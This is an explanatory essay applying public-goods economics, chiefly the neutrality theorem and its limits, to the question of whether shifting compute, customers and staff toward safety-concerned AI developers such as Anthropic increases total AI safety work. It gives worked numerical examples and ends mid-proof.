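# Whether shifting compute and market share toward safety-concerned AI developers raises total AI safety

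## What does it mean to shift resources toward cautious developers, and why is it proposed?

A small number of companies build the most capable AI systems, and their leaders disagree about how dangerous those systems may become. Some people who fear a catastrophe, such as AI systems escaping human control and disempowering or killing most of humanity, conclude that developers who share this fear should hold more of the industry's computing power, customers, money and staff. The idea is relevant to which company an investor funds, whose model a business buys, where a machine learning engineer works, and which developer a chip supplier or government serves first. Opponents reply that even a well-intentioned developer adds another competitor to the race to build more capable AI.

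A safety-concerned, or cautious, developer cares more than its rivals about avoiding an AI catastrophe, or thinks one is harder to avoid than they do. An unconcerned developer is the reverse. These labels describe what the people in charge value and believe, which outsiders can't observe directly. Most of the published argument concerns Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, founded by former OpenAI researchers. Part of the dispute is whether Anthropic is cautious.

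### Safety as a public good

Economists call something a public good when everyone benefits from it, including those who didn't pay for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A published test that detects deception in AI models is an example, since any developer can run it, even one that didn't help fund it. Free-riding means benefiting from such a good without helping to pay for it, as when a developer waits for a rival to fund the test and spends its own budget on a larger model. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party can gain by changing only its own choice, as when two developers both race because either would fall behind if it alone slowed down.

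Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, put numbers on that last case to set out a view they reject. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of cognitive task.) They think racing is so dangerous, even for the winner, that it serves nobody's interest. In the view they reject, which they set out mainly with states in mind, two actors each choose whether to race. If both hold back, each gets 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each actor does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. This result depends only on the order of the numbers.

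Safety budgets have a similar structure, except that each developer chooses an amount instead of a yes or a no. In equilibrium, each developer spends the amount that is best for it given what the others spend. Giving a cautious developer more money may therefore not raise total safety spending. Under certain conditions, a theorem in public economics implies that moving resources among contributors to a public good does not change the total they contribute.

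Customers, lawsuits and regulators give companies reasons to make their products safe. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that these reasons are weaker in AI than in most industries. Buyers can't judge how risky a complex model is. Much of the harm from a failure would fall on people who never bought the product, and the company earns little by protecting them. A company also can't pay out more than it owns, so it may give too little weight to a disaster large enough to bankrupt it.

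Shared safety work is research, tools and tests that lower risk for everyone, whoever paid for them. Own-model safety makes only the developer's own systems less dangerous, for example through extra weeks of testing before a release or staff who watch for misuse. Outsiders also benefit from own-model safety, since they would suffer if that model went wrong, but it doesn't make rivals' models safer.

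A single project can produce both own-model safety and shared safety work. Constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique that reduces a model's dependence on human feedback during training, is own-model safety when Anthropic applies it to Claude, and it becomes shared safety work once other developers can read how to do it. Safety spending is also hard to separate from capability spending, meaning resources used to make models more powerful. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sorts the company's research into capabilities, "alignment capabilities" (methods for training models to be helpful, honest and harmless) and "alignment science" (finding out whether those methods work). It also acknowledges a long debate over reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method made models both better behaved and more commercially valuable,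 and Anthropic counts it as safety research. Anyone adding up a developer's safety spending must first decide how to classify such cases.

### Transfers and additions

Suppose a cautious developer has 40 units of compute (the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI systems) and its rival has 60. In a transfer, the cautious developer gains 10 units and the rival loses 10, which leaves each with 50 and the total at 100. In an addition, the cautious developer gains 10 and the rival loses nothing, which leaves 50 against 60 and a total of 110. The cautious developer can do the same research with its extra 10 units in both cases, but the effects on everyone else differ considerably, because a transfer takes resources from a less careful competitor while an addition makes the whole industry bigger. Many real cases fall between the two. The displacement rate is the amount rivals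 lose for each unit one developer gains. At a rate of 0.5, the rival would drop to 55 and the total would rise to 105.

Developers get compute through contracts and subsidies, as when a cloud company rents chips to a developer or a government pays part of the cost of the developer's data centre. Askell and colleagues point out that when hardware, data or research talent is scarce, whoever gets to it first has an advantage. A contract for chips that a rival would otherwise have rented therefore mostly shifts compute away from the rival, but an order that leads a manufacturer to make more chips mostly adds to the total supply.

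Revenue moves between developers when customers switch from one company's model to another's. If a business is paying for AI for the first time, rivals lose no revenue, at least at first. Likewise, money invested in one developer might otherwise have gone to a rival or to something unrelated to AI.

Staff are the hardest resource to treat as a transfer between developers. An engineer who leaves an unconcerned developer for a cautious one fits that description, but many of the people a cautious developer hires come from elsewhere. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explains his move from a grant-making foundation to the company and addresses the objection that Anthropic already absorbs too much of the AI safety community's talent. He thinks the concern is real. When a cautious developer hires a researcher from a non-profit or a government institute, independent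 safety work loses that researcher and rival developers are unaffected, so the gain to safety is smaller than the gain to the developer.

### The case for a cautious developer at the frontier

The argument starts from the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that progress would probably continue, because more computation had predictably produced better models. It said it might prefer a slower transition but had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for".

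Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation that Carlsmith left and now works at Anthropic, thinks it would be bad on net if cautious people withdrew from AI companies, though all else equal he would like AI to move more slowly. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation in the table above. He says too many of the players don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may be willing to take them. In the table's terms, such a player likes a race at least as much as mutual restraint, so it would gain nothing from an agreement to hold back. Karnofsky says these players would welcome Anthropic dropping out because their odds would improve and recruiting would be easier. Even if everyone who thinks as he does stayed away from AI companies,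 he expects AI would slow only slightly, because the remaining players would take up the investment and a lot of the talent. He is married to Anthropic's president and told his interviewer that he is not a neutral party.

The next claim is that safety research needs frontier models, meaning the most capable ones in existence. Anthropic gives several reasons:

- Large models differ from small ones in kind, and some of the differences appear suddenly.
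- The most serious dangers may arise only in systems near human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human supervise them.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, the convincing evidence will have to come from large models.

Anthropic holds that a developer must build its own models to research their internal workings or training, and that paying for access to someone else's model isn't enough. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that people also argue that highly capable systems could do alignment research themselves, and OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher for this purpose. If safety research depends on capable models in these ways, slower AI progress also slows safety progress, so a delay helps safety less than it appears to.

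Finally, defenders argue that leading companies set norms. Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky named a successful and careful AI lab as one of four parts of his plan for the transition to advanced AI, according to 80,000 Hours. In the 2025 interview, he describes three ways such a company can reduce risk. It can make safety measures practical enough for competitors to adopt, which lowers the safety tax (the performance or speed a developer gives up to make a system safe). It can gain in recruitment or reputation from being responsible, so that competitors have to match it, which he calls a race to the top. And it can tell the public how its own models behave in tests and in use, whatever its competitors choose to do. Carlsmith adds that such a company can support suitable regulation and pauses, and can switch to large-scale automated safety research when the time comes.

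How much this helps depends on how hard the technical problem is. Anthropic treats three cases as plausible. If existing techniques are already nearly sufficient, catastrophe is unlikely whichever developer leads, and Anthropic's existence makes little difference. If the problem is hard but soluble, the research could decide the outcome, and Anthropic expects to matter most in this case. If nobody can solve the problem, Anthropic sees its job as proving that and warning others, which would mean gathering evidence against its own product.

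### The case against

Critics of the strategy often agree with its supporters about the danger. Their first objection is that a cautious developer adds a competitor. According to Askell and colleagues, a company that cuts its safety effort to move faster improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. They also note that in a continuing race, a front-runner has less incentive to trade safety for speed the further ahead it is. By that reasoning, a strong second-place company increases the leader's incentive to make that trade, whatever the second company's intentions.

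A cautious developer also speeds up capabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that needing large models for safety research creates "a difficult trade-off", since the research could bring dangerous technology into use sooner. In 2023 it said that it generally did not publish its capabilities work. It had also kept the first Claude, trained in the spring of 2022, for research, and began deploying it only once the gap to the best public systems had narrowed. Critics see the acceleration as a harm that the research has to outweigh, and some doubt that it does. 80,000 Hours reports the criticism that staying at the frontier offsets Anthropic's useful research significantly or entirely. Karnofsky concedes that some people now work on capabilities out of concern for safety, and that progress would be slower without them.

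Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum challenge the assumption that the technology is coming anyway. They argue that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too, and they favor international cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence instead. Their argument is about governments. It applies to companies only if companies respond to one another in the same way, which Karnofsky denies about several of Anthropic's competitors.

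Another objection, which Carlsmith lists among those to his own decision, is that people known for their concern about AI make the industry more respectable by joining it. The public may think they approve of a developer more than they do, and may trust the company more than it deserves. A community with many friends and colleagues inside one company may also become less willing to criticise it.

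The last complaint is that the caution won't survive commercial pressure. In *Anthropic*, his notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the essay doesn't discuss anyone's incentives. He writes that founders, funders, employees and the organisation itself all face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a claim that they will resist needs an extended justification. He also asks why other laboratories would take notice of the safety work Anthropic publishes. Carlsmith is himself wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. He has accepted shares in the company for now, partly because of what he could donate, and acknowledges that staff who hold shares lose money when they decide in favour of safety.

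An April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, makes the complaint through satire. It urges worried staff to quit and start a safer lab, where a non-profit board controls a for-profit company, and pretends that nobody has tried this. OpenAI already had that structure, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI.

### Where the two sides part

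The disagreement is narrower than it looks from the outside. Carlsmith puts a probability of at least ten per cent on this technology destroying humanity's future. He thinks that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it anyway. He supports coordinated, enforced limits on AI development, as many of the critics do. He also thinks Anthropic is net positive in expectation, though he is less sure than he would like to be. When he imagines the industry without Anthropic he likes it less, but he warns that the comparison has to include what its staff would be doing instead. People who agree with him about the danger can still disagree about the strategy, depending on how they answer these questions:

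- If a cautious developer shrank or closed, how much of its compute, revenue and staff would pass to its rivals, and how much would leave the frontier altogether?
- How much is a slight slowing of AI progress worth?
- Does the most useful safety research require a developer at the very front, or would one a step behind learn nearly as much?
- Of each extra dollar that a cautious developer receives, how much goes to safety, and how much of that goes to work that others can use?
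- When one developer spends more on shared safety work, do the others spend less?
- Do rivals respond to a strong cautious competitor by copying its safeguards or by dropping some of their own?
- Can the least careful developer cause a catastrophe by itself, however well the cautious one behaves?
- Would a cautious developer leave the race if safety required it? Carlsmith thinks such a time may come for Anthropic, and wishes he were more confident that the company would go through with it.

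## When does moving resources leave total safety unchanged?

Tabarrok's *A Geometric Proof of the Neutrality Theorem* describes how a planner who wants more of a public good could transfer income to the people who value it most. Funding cautious developers is one case of this idea. Under certain conditions, the transfer leaves the total unchanged, because the people who receive money contribute more, the people who lose it contribute less, and the two changes cancel exactly.

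Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution of Income*, proved this neutrality result for individuals who pay voluntarily for one public good. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, extended it and worked out what happens when a transfer changes who contributes. The 1986 paper's results startled economists at the time and are now taught in most graduate courses, according to Andreoni and Kanbur's *Guest editor's introduction* (2007). Economists have since applied the model to military alliances, global environmental problems and open source software (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, 2020). None of these works is about AI. Applying the theorem to AI developers means treating each developer as one of Warr's consumers, with capability as the good it buys for itself and shared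 safety work as the public good.

### The model and the proof

Developer i splits its resources, wᵢ, between capability spending, xᵢ, and shared safety work, gᵢ, so wᵢ = xᵢ + gᵢ. G is the sum of every developer's gᵢ. Each developer wants both its own xᵢ and G to be large, and doesn't mind who contributes to G. Cautious developers put more weight on G. The developers' choices form a Nash equilibrium.

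Suppose for now that every developer contributes something. This proof follows Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*:

1. A developer at its best split gains nothing by moving one more unit from safety to capability, or the other way. The last unit of each must therefore be worth the same to it. What those units are worth depends only on xᵢ and G, so for any given G there is one level of capability spending that satisfies the developer. Call it fᵢ(G). It rises with G, provided that a richer developer would want more of both things.
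2. The developer spends the rest on shared safety work: gᵢ = wᵢ − fᵢ(G).
3. Add up these equations for all n developers, and write W for their combined resources. This gives G = W − f₁(G) − … − fₙ(G), or G + f₁(G) + … + fₙ(G) = W.
4. The left-hand side rises as G rises, so only one value of G can satisfy the equation. It depends on W and on what the developers want. It doesn't depend on how they divide W between them, because the separate wᵢ have dropped out.
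5. Since a transfer leaves G where it was, it also leaves each fᵢ(G) where it was. Every developer keeps its old capability budget and changes its safety contribution by exactly the amount it gained or lost.

The proof depends mainly on Step 1, which shows that a contributor's wealth has no separate influence on its capability budget once G is known. Cornes and Hartley describe the contributors as behaving, in this respect, like a single person with a single purse. The developers can still disagree about safety to any extent, because the proof doesn't require the functions f₁ to fₙ to be alike.

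### A worked example

In this example, each developer's payoff is (1 − a) ln x + a ln G, where a is the weight it puts on shared safety work. The cautious developer has a weight of 0.4 and 70 units of resources, and the unconcerned one has a weight of 0.2 and 130 units.

The last unit of capability is worth (1 − a)/x and the last unit of shared safety work is worth a/G. Setting the two equal gives x = 1.5G for the cautious developer and x = 4G for the unconcerned one. Their budgets add up to G + 1.5G + 4G = 6.5G = 200, so G is about 30.8. The first column of the table shows the full equilibrium. The second shows the equilibrium after 5 units move from the unconcerned developer to the cautious one, and the third shows it after the cautious developer receives 10 units from outside the industry and its rival loses nothing. Small discrepancies in the sums come from rounding.

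| | Start | 5 units move to the cautious developer | Cautious developer gets 10 from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious developer: resources | 70 | 75 | 80 |
| Cautious developer: capability | 46.2 | 46.2 | 48.5 |
| Cautious developer: shared safety work | 23.8 | 28.8 | 31.5 |
| Unconcerned developer: resources | 130 | 125 | 130 |
| Unconcerned developer: capability | 123.1 | 123.1 | 129.2 |
| Unconcerned developer: shared safety work | 6.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
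| Total shared safety work, G | 30.8 | 30.8 | 32.3 |

The transfer changes only who funds safety, because each developer adjusts to the other's contribution. If its rival's contribution stayed fixed, the cautious developer would spend 0.4 of each extra unit on safety, and the unconcerned developer would cut its safety spending by 0.2 for each unit it lost. Moving 5 units would then add 2 and remove 1, for a net gain of 1. But the unconcerned developer responds to its rival's increase of 2 by cutting another 1.6, and the cautious developer responds to its rival's cut of 1 by adding 0.6. These responses cancel the initial gain. The adjustments continue until the cautious developer's contribution has risen by 5 and the unconcerned developer's has fallen by 5, leaving the total unchanged.

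The transfer also doesn't reduce the unconcerned developer's capability budget, which is what supporters of the strategy would most like to reduce. That budget stays at 123.1 because the developer cuts safety work instead. The cautious developer doesn't become a stronger competitor either, so the critics' worry about an intensified race doesn't apply in this case.

Adding outside resources raises G only slightly. Of the 10 units added in the third column, only 1.5 become extra shared safety work. The cautious developer uses 2.3 for capability. The remaining 6.2 are offset by the unconcerned developer, which responds to its rival's extra safety work by moving that amount from safety to capability. Capability and total safety would be the same if the 10 units had gone to the unconcerned developer. When part of a developer's gain comes from its rival, only the net addition affects G, so at a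 displacement rate of 0.5, half of the gain counts.

Cornes and Hartley show that an added unit of resources always raises the total by less than the least generous contributor would add if it received that unit and acted alone. In the example, 0.15 of each added unit reaches G, while the unconcerned developer acting alone would contribute 0.2. The increase shrinks as the number of contributors grows. If each of ten contributors would spend half of an extra dollar on the public good when acting alone, giving the group an extra dollar raises the total by only one eleventh of a dollar.

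These are strong predictions, and some economists distrust the model because of them. Faias and colleagues quote a description of its results as "apparently implausible". One result is that two contributors with the same preferences must spend the same amount on themselves, even if their incomes differ. Two equally cautious developers, one somewhat larger than the other, would therefore have identical capability budgets, and the larger one would put all its extra resources into shared safety work. Likewise, a developer that won a rival's customers would spend all the revenue gained from them on safety research that the rival could use. That would be odd behavior for a company, and if real developers don't behave that way, at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail for them.

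### The conditions

The result requires everyone who gains or loses resources to contribute to safety both before and after the transfer. A non-contributor has no safety spending to cut, so step 1 of the proof doesn't hold for it, and a transfer involving it can change total safety.

Neutrality also requires that no developer lose more than it was contributing. Ley (1996), also titled *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, draws the limits for two parties. In the example, the unconcerned developer can lose up to 6.9 units and the cautious developer up to 23.8, so neutrality holds as long as the cautious developer has between 46.2 and 76.9 of the 200 units. This means that only about 3.5 per cent of the industry's total can move toward the cautious developer before neutrality fails, and the limit is lower still if the unconcerned developer spends less on shared safety work. The theorem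 is therefore least likely to cover large shifts toward the cautious developer, which are the shifts that developer's supporters hope for.

A unit of resources must produce the same amount of shared safety work at every developer, which rules out differences in research skill. The work must also be shared, because work that only makes a developer's own model safer doesn't add to G in the way the proof requires.

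Warr's proof covers a single public good, and he says the analysis "does not extend directly" when people contribute to two or more. AI safety research is several goods, and a developer that pays for tests of dangerous capabilities may fund no work on methods for reading a model's internal workings. Faias and colleagues describe a 2010 paper by Cornes and Itaya in which neutrality still holds if some contributors link the goods. Suppose one developer funds only work on models' internals, a second funds both that and testing, and a third funds only testing. When money moves from the first to the third, the first cuts its work on internals, the second shifts money from testing to internals to fill the gap, and the third expands testing, so both totals stay the same. The argument fails without the second developer, because no one else funds both goods.

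The developers must also make their choices independently. As Tabarrok points out, the theorem doesn't carry over in general if they bargain, for example by promising to spend more if the others do. Agreements between developers could therefore raise total safety where a transfer can't.

Information matters too. The evidence comes from work on the crowding-out theorem, a companion result about government spending. Suppose a government taxes each developer in the example 3 units and spends the 6 on shared safety research. The developers cut their own contributions by 3 each, and G stays at 30.8. Tabarrok shows that this follows from neutrality, because taxing one contributor and buying the public good directly has the same effect as giving the money to another contributor. Barbieri and Malueg find that when contributors have private information, government spending can displace theirs by less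 than, exactly, or more than one for one. AI developers can read each other's published research but usually can't see each other's safety budgets or plans, so exact offsetting would be something of a coincidence. We can't tell from this finding whether the offset would be too small or too large.

### Competition over capability

The condition that looks hardest to meet is that a developer cares only about its own capability spending and G. AI companies compete, so a developer with a given budget is worse off if its rivals have bigger budgets. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian warn that the result is sensitive to this assumption, and that adding other concerns will make the result fail for some payoffs.

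Competition over capability doesn't by itself make the theorem fail. The following argument is derived here, not taken from the economists cited above. Let each developer's payoff depend on its own capability spending, its rivals' capability spending and G. Start at an equilibrium and move 5 units to the cautious developer, as before. Suppose the unconcerned developer responds as the theorem predicts, keeping its capability budget and cutting its contribution by 5. What should the cautious developer do?

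The cautious developer's capability spending and G must always add up to its own resources plus its rival's contribution. With the figures from the table, that sum was 70 + 6.9 = 76.9 before the transfer and is 75 + 1.9 = 76.9 afterwards. The cautious developer therefore faces the same trade-off between capability and G as before, against a rival with the same capability budget. If its old combination was the best one then, it still is, and to keep it the developer must contribute exactly 5 more. The same reasoning applies to the unconcerned developer, whose sum is 153.8 both before the transfer (130 + 23.8) and after it (125 + 28.8). Each developer's response is the best reply to the other's, so the old capability budgets and the old G are still an equilibrium.

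If we replace ln x in the example with the logarithm of the developer's share of all capability spending, the developers care only about their relative position and safety. In equilibrium, the cautious developer spends 53.9 on capability and contributes 16.1 to safety, while the other spends 88.1 and contributes 41.9, so G is 58.0. These levels differ from those in the table because a developer's capability spending also raises the total, so its share grows by a smaller proportion than its spending. Neutrality still holds. After a transfer of 5 units to the cautious developer, it contributes 21.1 and the other contributes 36.9, while both capability budgets and G stay the same.

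The argument also holds when developers fear their rivals' models as well as wanting to beat them. A rival's capability spending then affects a developer's payoff through danger as well as competition, but the transfer doesn't change that spending.

The argument has two gaps. The first is that a developer that gains 5 units can choose capability budgets that were previously out of reach, between 70 and 75 in the example, and it might prefer one of these to its old choice. Tabarrok's statement of the theorem rules this out by assuming convex preferences, meaning that a developer likes a mixture of two options at least as much as the worse of the two. If a newly available budget were strictly better than the old choice, a small step toward it would normally be an improvement too, and the developer could already have taken that step before the transfer. This assumption can fail in a race with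 a threshold. If a training run that would win the race takes 72 units, the cautious developer can't do it with 70 but can with 75, and it may abandon nearly all of its safety work to do so. The second gap is that a contest may have several equilibria. The original one is still an equilibrium after a transfer, but nothing guarantees that the developers will stay there.

Neutrality fails when a developer cares about its own contribution, because a transfer changes that contribution even when G and the capability budgets stay the same. Economists who study charity call this motive warm glow. According to Faias and colleagues, Andreoni showed in 1989 that when givers have this motive, a transfer raises the total only if the recipient is more altruistic than the person who loses the money, meaning that the recipient cares more about the total relative to their own giving. An AI developer might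 value its own contribution because safety research attracts staff or improves its reputation, which is part of Karnofsky's case for a race to the top. A developer that benefits in this way won't simply withdraw its research when a rival does more.

### An experimental test

Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger (2009), in *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, tested the theorem on 128 student volunteers in Montpellier. The students played in fixed groups of four, with 80 tokens per group in each round, and each student divided their tokens between a private account and a public one. A token in the public account paid 15 points to every member of the group. The first token in the private account paid its owner 40 points, and each further token paid 2 points less than the one before. The thirteenth paid 16 and the fourteenth 14, so a student who wanted the most points for themselves would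 keep 13 tokens and contribute the rest.

After ten rounds, the experimenters announced ten more, which the students hadn't expected. In one treatment, everyone received 20 tokens a round in the first half, then two members of each group received 15 and two received 25 in the second. Another treatment reversed this order. Two control treatments kept the same distribution throughout, one equal and one unequal. Each treatment had eight groups. In theory, students with 15, 20 and 25 tokens should contribute 2, 7 and 12 respectively, so each group's total should be 28 under either distribution.

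Group totals did not change significantly. The average contribution per student went from 10.12 to 9.12 tokens when incomes became unequal (p = 0.20) and from 8.73 to 8.22 when they became equal (p = 0.38). Contributions also fell in both control treatments, by 0.32 and 0.63. Throughout, the students contributed more than the theory predicts, mostly because the poorer ones did.

This is fairly weak support. A fall of one token in ten isn't negligible, and with eight groups per treatment the test could easily miss a real effect of that size. A regression that allowed for differences between groups did find a significant drop in the treatment where incomes became unequal, which Maurice and colleagues attribute to one unusual group whose members gave away almost everything they had. The game was also easier than the theorem's setting, because keeping 13 tokens was the best choice for a selfish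 player whatever the others did. Players therefore didn't have to notice a partner's cutback and make up for it, as AI developers would have to.

Individual students changed their contributions by less than the 5 tokens that the theory predicts, which is the full amount each gained or lost. When incomes became unequal, those who gained raised their contributions by 2.53, while those who lost cut theirs by 4.53. When incomes became equal, the changes were 2.68 and 3.71 respectively. All of these changes except the 4.53 were significantly smaller than 5. The 2009 paper found a significant difference between gainers and losers when incomes became unequal, but Maurice, Rouaix and Willinger call the asymmetry insignificant in the version they published in 2013.

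The totals held roughly steady because two incomplete adjustments partly offset each other. Private spending did not stay fixed, although the theorem requires it to. Students who gained 5 tokens when incomes became unequal kept about 2.5 of them for their private accounts. If a cautious AI developer behaved the same way, a transfer would increase its capability even if total shared safety work stayed the same.

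## When does a transfer raise or lower shared safety work?

A transfer between developers can change total shared safety work if some of them contribute nothing, if they differ in skill, if they benefit privately from contributing, or if they fund different kinds of work. In each case the total can rise or fall, and knowing which developer is more cautious often isn't enough to predict which will happen.

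The economists' examples are households, charities and countries rather than AI developers, so the numbers below are invented. Unless stated otherwise, each developer's payoff is again (1 − a) ln x + a ln G, where a is 0.4 for the cautious developer and 0.2 for the unconcerned one.

### Developers that contribute nothing

Suppose each developer has 100 units. In the earlier example, where both contributed to safety, the unconcerned developer spent 123.1 on capability. Now it has only 100, so it puts everything into capability. The cautious developer is the only one contributing to safety. It spends 0.4 of its resources on safety, which makes G 40 and leaves 60 for capability. The unconcerned developer has no reason to contribute, because its last unit of capability is worth 0.8/100 = 0.008 to it, while a first unit of safety work would be worth 0.2/40 = 0.005.

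If 10 units move to the cautious developer, it spends 44 of its 110 units on safety and 66 on capability. Its rival has no safety work to cut, so the rival's capability spending falls by the full 10, to 90. G rises from 40 to 44, and total capability spending falls from 160 to 156. Supporters of the strategy hope for this result. In *On the private provision of public goods*, Bergstrom, Blume and Varian showed that transfers large enough to change who contributes also change the total contributed. Faias and colleagues confirm that in the 1986 model, moving money from a non-contributor to a contributor always raises that total.

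By the same logic, a transfer to a small cautious developer can lower shared safety work. Suppose the cautious developer has 20 units and its rival has 180. The rival contributes 36 to shared safety work. The cautious developer is short of resources and considers that enough, so it spends all 20 on capability. If 10 units move from the rival to the cautious developer, it spends those on capability too, and the rival cuts its contribution to 34. The transfer lowers shared safety work by 2 and raises total capability spending by 2.

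| Cautious developer's resources, out of 200 | Who contributes | Change in G for each unit moved to the cautious developer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 46.2 | Only the unconcerned developer | −0.2 |
| 46.2 to 76.9 | Both | 0 |
| Above 76.9 | Only the cautious developer | +0.4 |

Total safety work, G, is 40 when the unconcerned developer has all the resources, 30.8 throughout the middle range, and 80 when the cautious developer has all the resources. The total is lowest when both developers contribute because each relies on the other's work.

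Non-contributors may be common. Lancaster (1996), in *Mixing Government with Voluntaryism*, says people may contribute nothing because they have few resources or because they care more than others do about private consumption. Such people can act in good faith and still see no need for more of the public good than others already provide. As a group grows, its poorest or least interested members stop contributing first, until only the richest or most interested still contribute. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, found that the fraction who contribute shrinks to zero as the economy grows. He took this as evidence against the model because it doesn't match how people give to charity.

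When neither party contributes to G, a transfer between them does not change it. For example, if customers move from one unconcerned developer to another and neither funds shared safety work, only capability spending moves with them.

#### Concentration

An unequal split of resources can raise the total even when developers have identical values. Suppose two developers both have a weight of 0.3. If each has 100 units, both contribute and G is 35.3. If one has 150 and the other 50, only the larger one contributes and G is 45. *In praise of inequality* (de Meza, Itaya and Myles, 1997) proves a related result about welfare. When everybody contributes, everybody ends up equally well off even if their incomes differ, so small redistributions have no effect. But enough inequality to leave only the rich contributing can raise social welfare.

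*Improving Public Good Supply and Income Equality* (Buchholz and Rübbelke, 2020) gives an example with 16 identical parties. If they have equal incomes and each acts alone, they spend one seventeenth of the group's income on the public good. If one party has two fifths of the income and the others share the rest equally, that party spends one fifth of the group's income on the good and the others contribute nothing. All 16 are then better off than when they had equal incomes and acted alone. One fifth is also what the 16 parties would provide with equal incomes under a cooperative scheme in which each pays according to how much it values the good.

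Applied to AI, this argument favors having one large developer, whether or not it is cautious. Concentrating resources this way also has a drawback that households don't face. The largest party's private spending rises from one seventeenth of the total to one fifth, so the leading developer's capability budget more than triples, even though the industry's total capability spending falls.

Non-contributors might even agree to fund a contributor. Faias and colleagues describe a result of Cornes and Sandler (2000) in which transfers from several non-contributors to one contributor make everyone better off. Suppose one cautious developer faces five unconcerned rivals, each developer has 100 units, and each rival gives the cautious one 1 unit. The rivals lose 1 per cent of their capability spending but gain 5 per cent more shared safety work, and by their own standards they are better off. With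 only four rivals, they wouldn't benefit. The rivals would have to act together, since each would prefer the others to pay. They would also be funding a competitor, whose capability budget rises from 60 to 63, and the calculation of their gain ignores the effects of competition.

#### Evidence and complications

*An Empirical Test of Neutrality and the Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Brunner, 1997) examines whether income inequality affects donations to American public radio. It compares stations' 1986 donation totals with 1990 census data on incomes in their listening areas, adjusting for differences in government support. Donations were higher where incomes were more unequal, as the theory predicts when many people give nothing. This evidence is suggestive at best, because cities with unequal incomes also differ in other ways. According to *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods*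 (Barbieri and Malueg, 2014), later studies have found that inequality can raise contributions, lower them or make no detectable difference.

Barbieri and Malueg also show that making someone's income steadier can change their average contribution, even if their average income stays the same. Suppose a cautious developer's rivals contribute 30 units whatever it does, and it contributes 0.4 of its resources minus 18, or nothing if that is negative. If it has 20 units in half of all years and 80 in the other half, it contributes 0 and 14, an average of 7. A long-term contract that guarantees it 50 units every year cuts its average contribution to 2. Steadier resources can also raise the average contribution, because the effect depends on how a developer's contributions rise with its resources. If rivals do respond, they offset only part of the change.

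Price changes further complicate the non-contributor result. Faias and colleagues report work by Villanacci and Zenginobuz in which people buy several private goods and transfers change the prices of those goods. Moving resources from a non-contributor to a contributor can then raise or lower the total. For example, if the cautious developer spends a larger share of its budget on chips than its rival does, a transfer to it may raise chip prices and reduce what its whole budget can buy. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* adds that neutrality depends on contributors ignoring their own effect on prices, an assumption that is less suitable for a company that orders hundreds of thousands of chips than for a household.

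### Differences in skill

Suppose the cautious developer is twice as productive as its unconcerned rival at shared safety work, so each unit it spends on safety yields 2 units of G. It has 30 units of resources and its rival has 170. The table's first two columns of figures show the effect of moving 10 units from the rival to the cautious developer. In the last two columns, the rival is the more productive one, and the cautious developer starts with 90 units to the rival's 110. The example uses a different split here because the cautious developer now contributes only if it has more than 75 units, so starting it at 30 would bring back the non-contributor problem.

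| | Cautious more skilled: 30/170 | After transfer: 40/160 | Unconcerned more skilled: 90/110 | After transfer: 100/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious developer: capability | 26.5 | 27.7 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Unconcerned developer: capability | 141.5 | 147.7 | 95.4 | 92.3 |
| Cautious developer: spending on safety | 3.5 | 12.3 | 18.5 | 30.8 |
| Unconcerned developer: spending on safety | 28.5 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 7.7 |
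| Shared safety work produced, G | 35.4 | 36.9 | 47.7 | 46.2 |

In the first case, the transfer raises G by 1.5, but it also raises the unconcerned developer's capability spending by 6.2, so it would not serve someone who wants to restrain that developer. The unconcerned developer loses 10 units and cuts its safety spending by 16.2. The cautious developer spends only 8.8 more on safety, but it more than replaces the lost work because it is better at safety research. The industry therefore produces more safety research with a smaller safety budget, and both companies put the savings into capability.

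A larger transfer eventually does restrain the unconcerned developer. Its capability budget rises until the cautious developer has 47.6 units. At that point, the unconcerned developer stops contributing to shared safety work and spends its remaining 152.4 units on capability. Each further unit it loses comes out of its capability budget and adds 0.8 to G. That budget returns to its original 141.5 only when the cautious developer has 58.5 units, nearly twice what the cautious developer started with.

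When the unconcerned developer is the more skilled one, the effects reverse. The transfer moves safety work to the less productive laboratory, G falls by 1.5, and both developers cut capability to make up part of the shortfall. The recipient is worse off by its own standards, with less capability and less safety than before the transfer.

Ley, in *Public-Good Productivity Differentials and Non-Cooperative Public-Good Provision*, proves that small transfers from a less productive contributor to a more productive one raise the total, for any number of contributors. The proof assumes constant returns, meaning that a contributor's tenth unit of spending produces as much as its first, and it works by contradiction:

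1. Suppose the transfer doesn't raise G. Since each contributor's capability spending rises and falls with G, nobody's capability spending goes up.
2. The two developers involved still have the same resources between them, so their combined safety spending can't have fallen. The recipient must have increased its safety spending by at least as much as the other cut its own.
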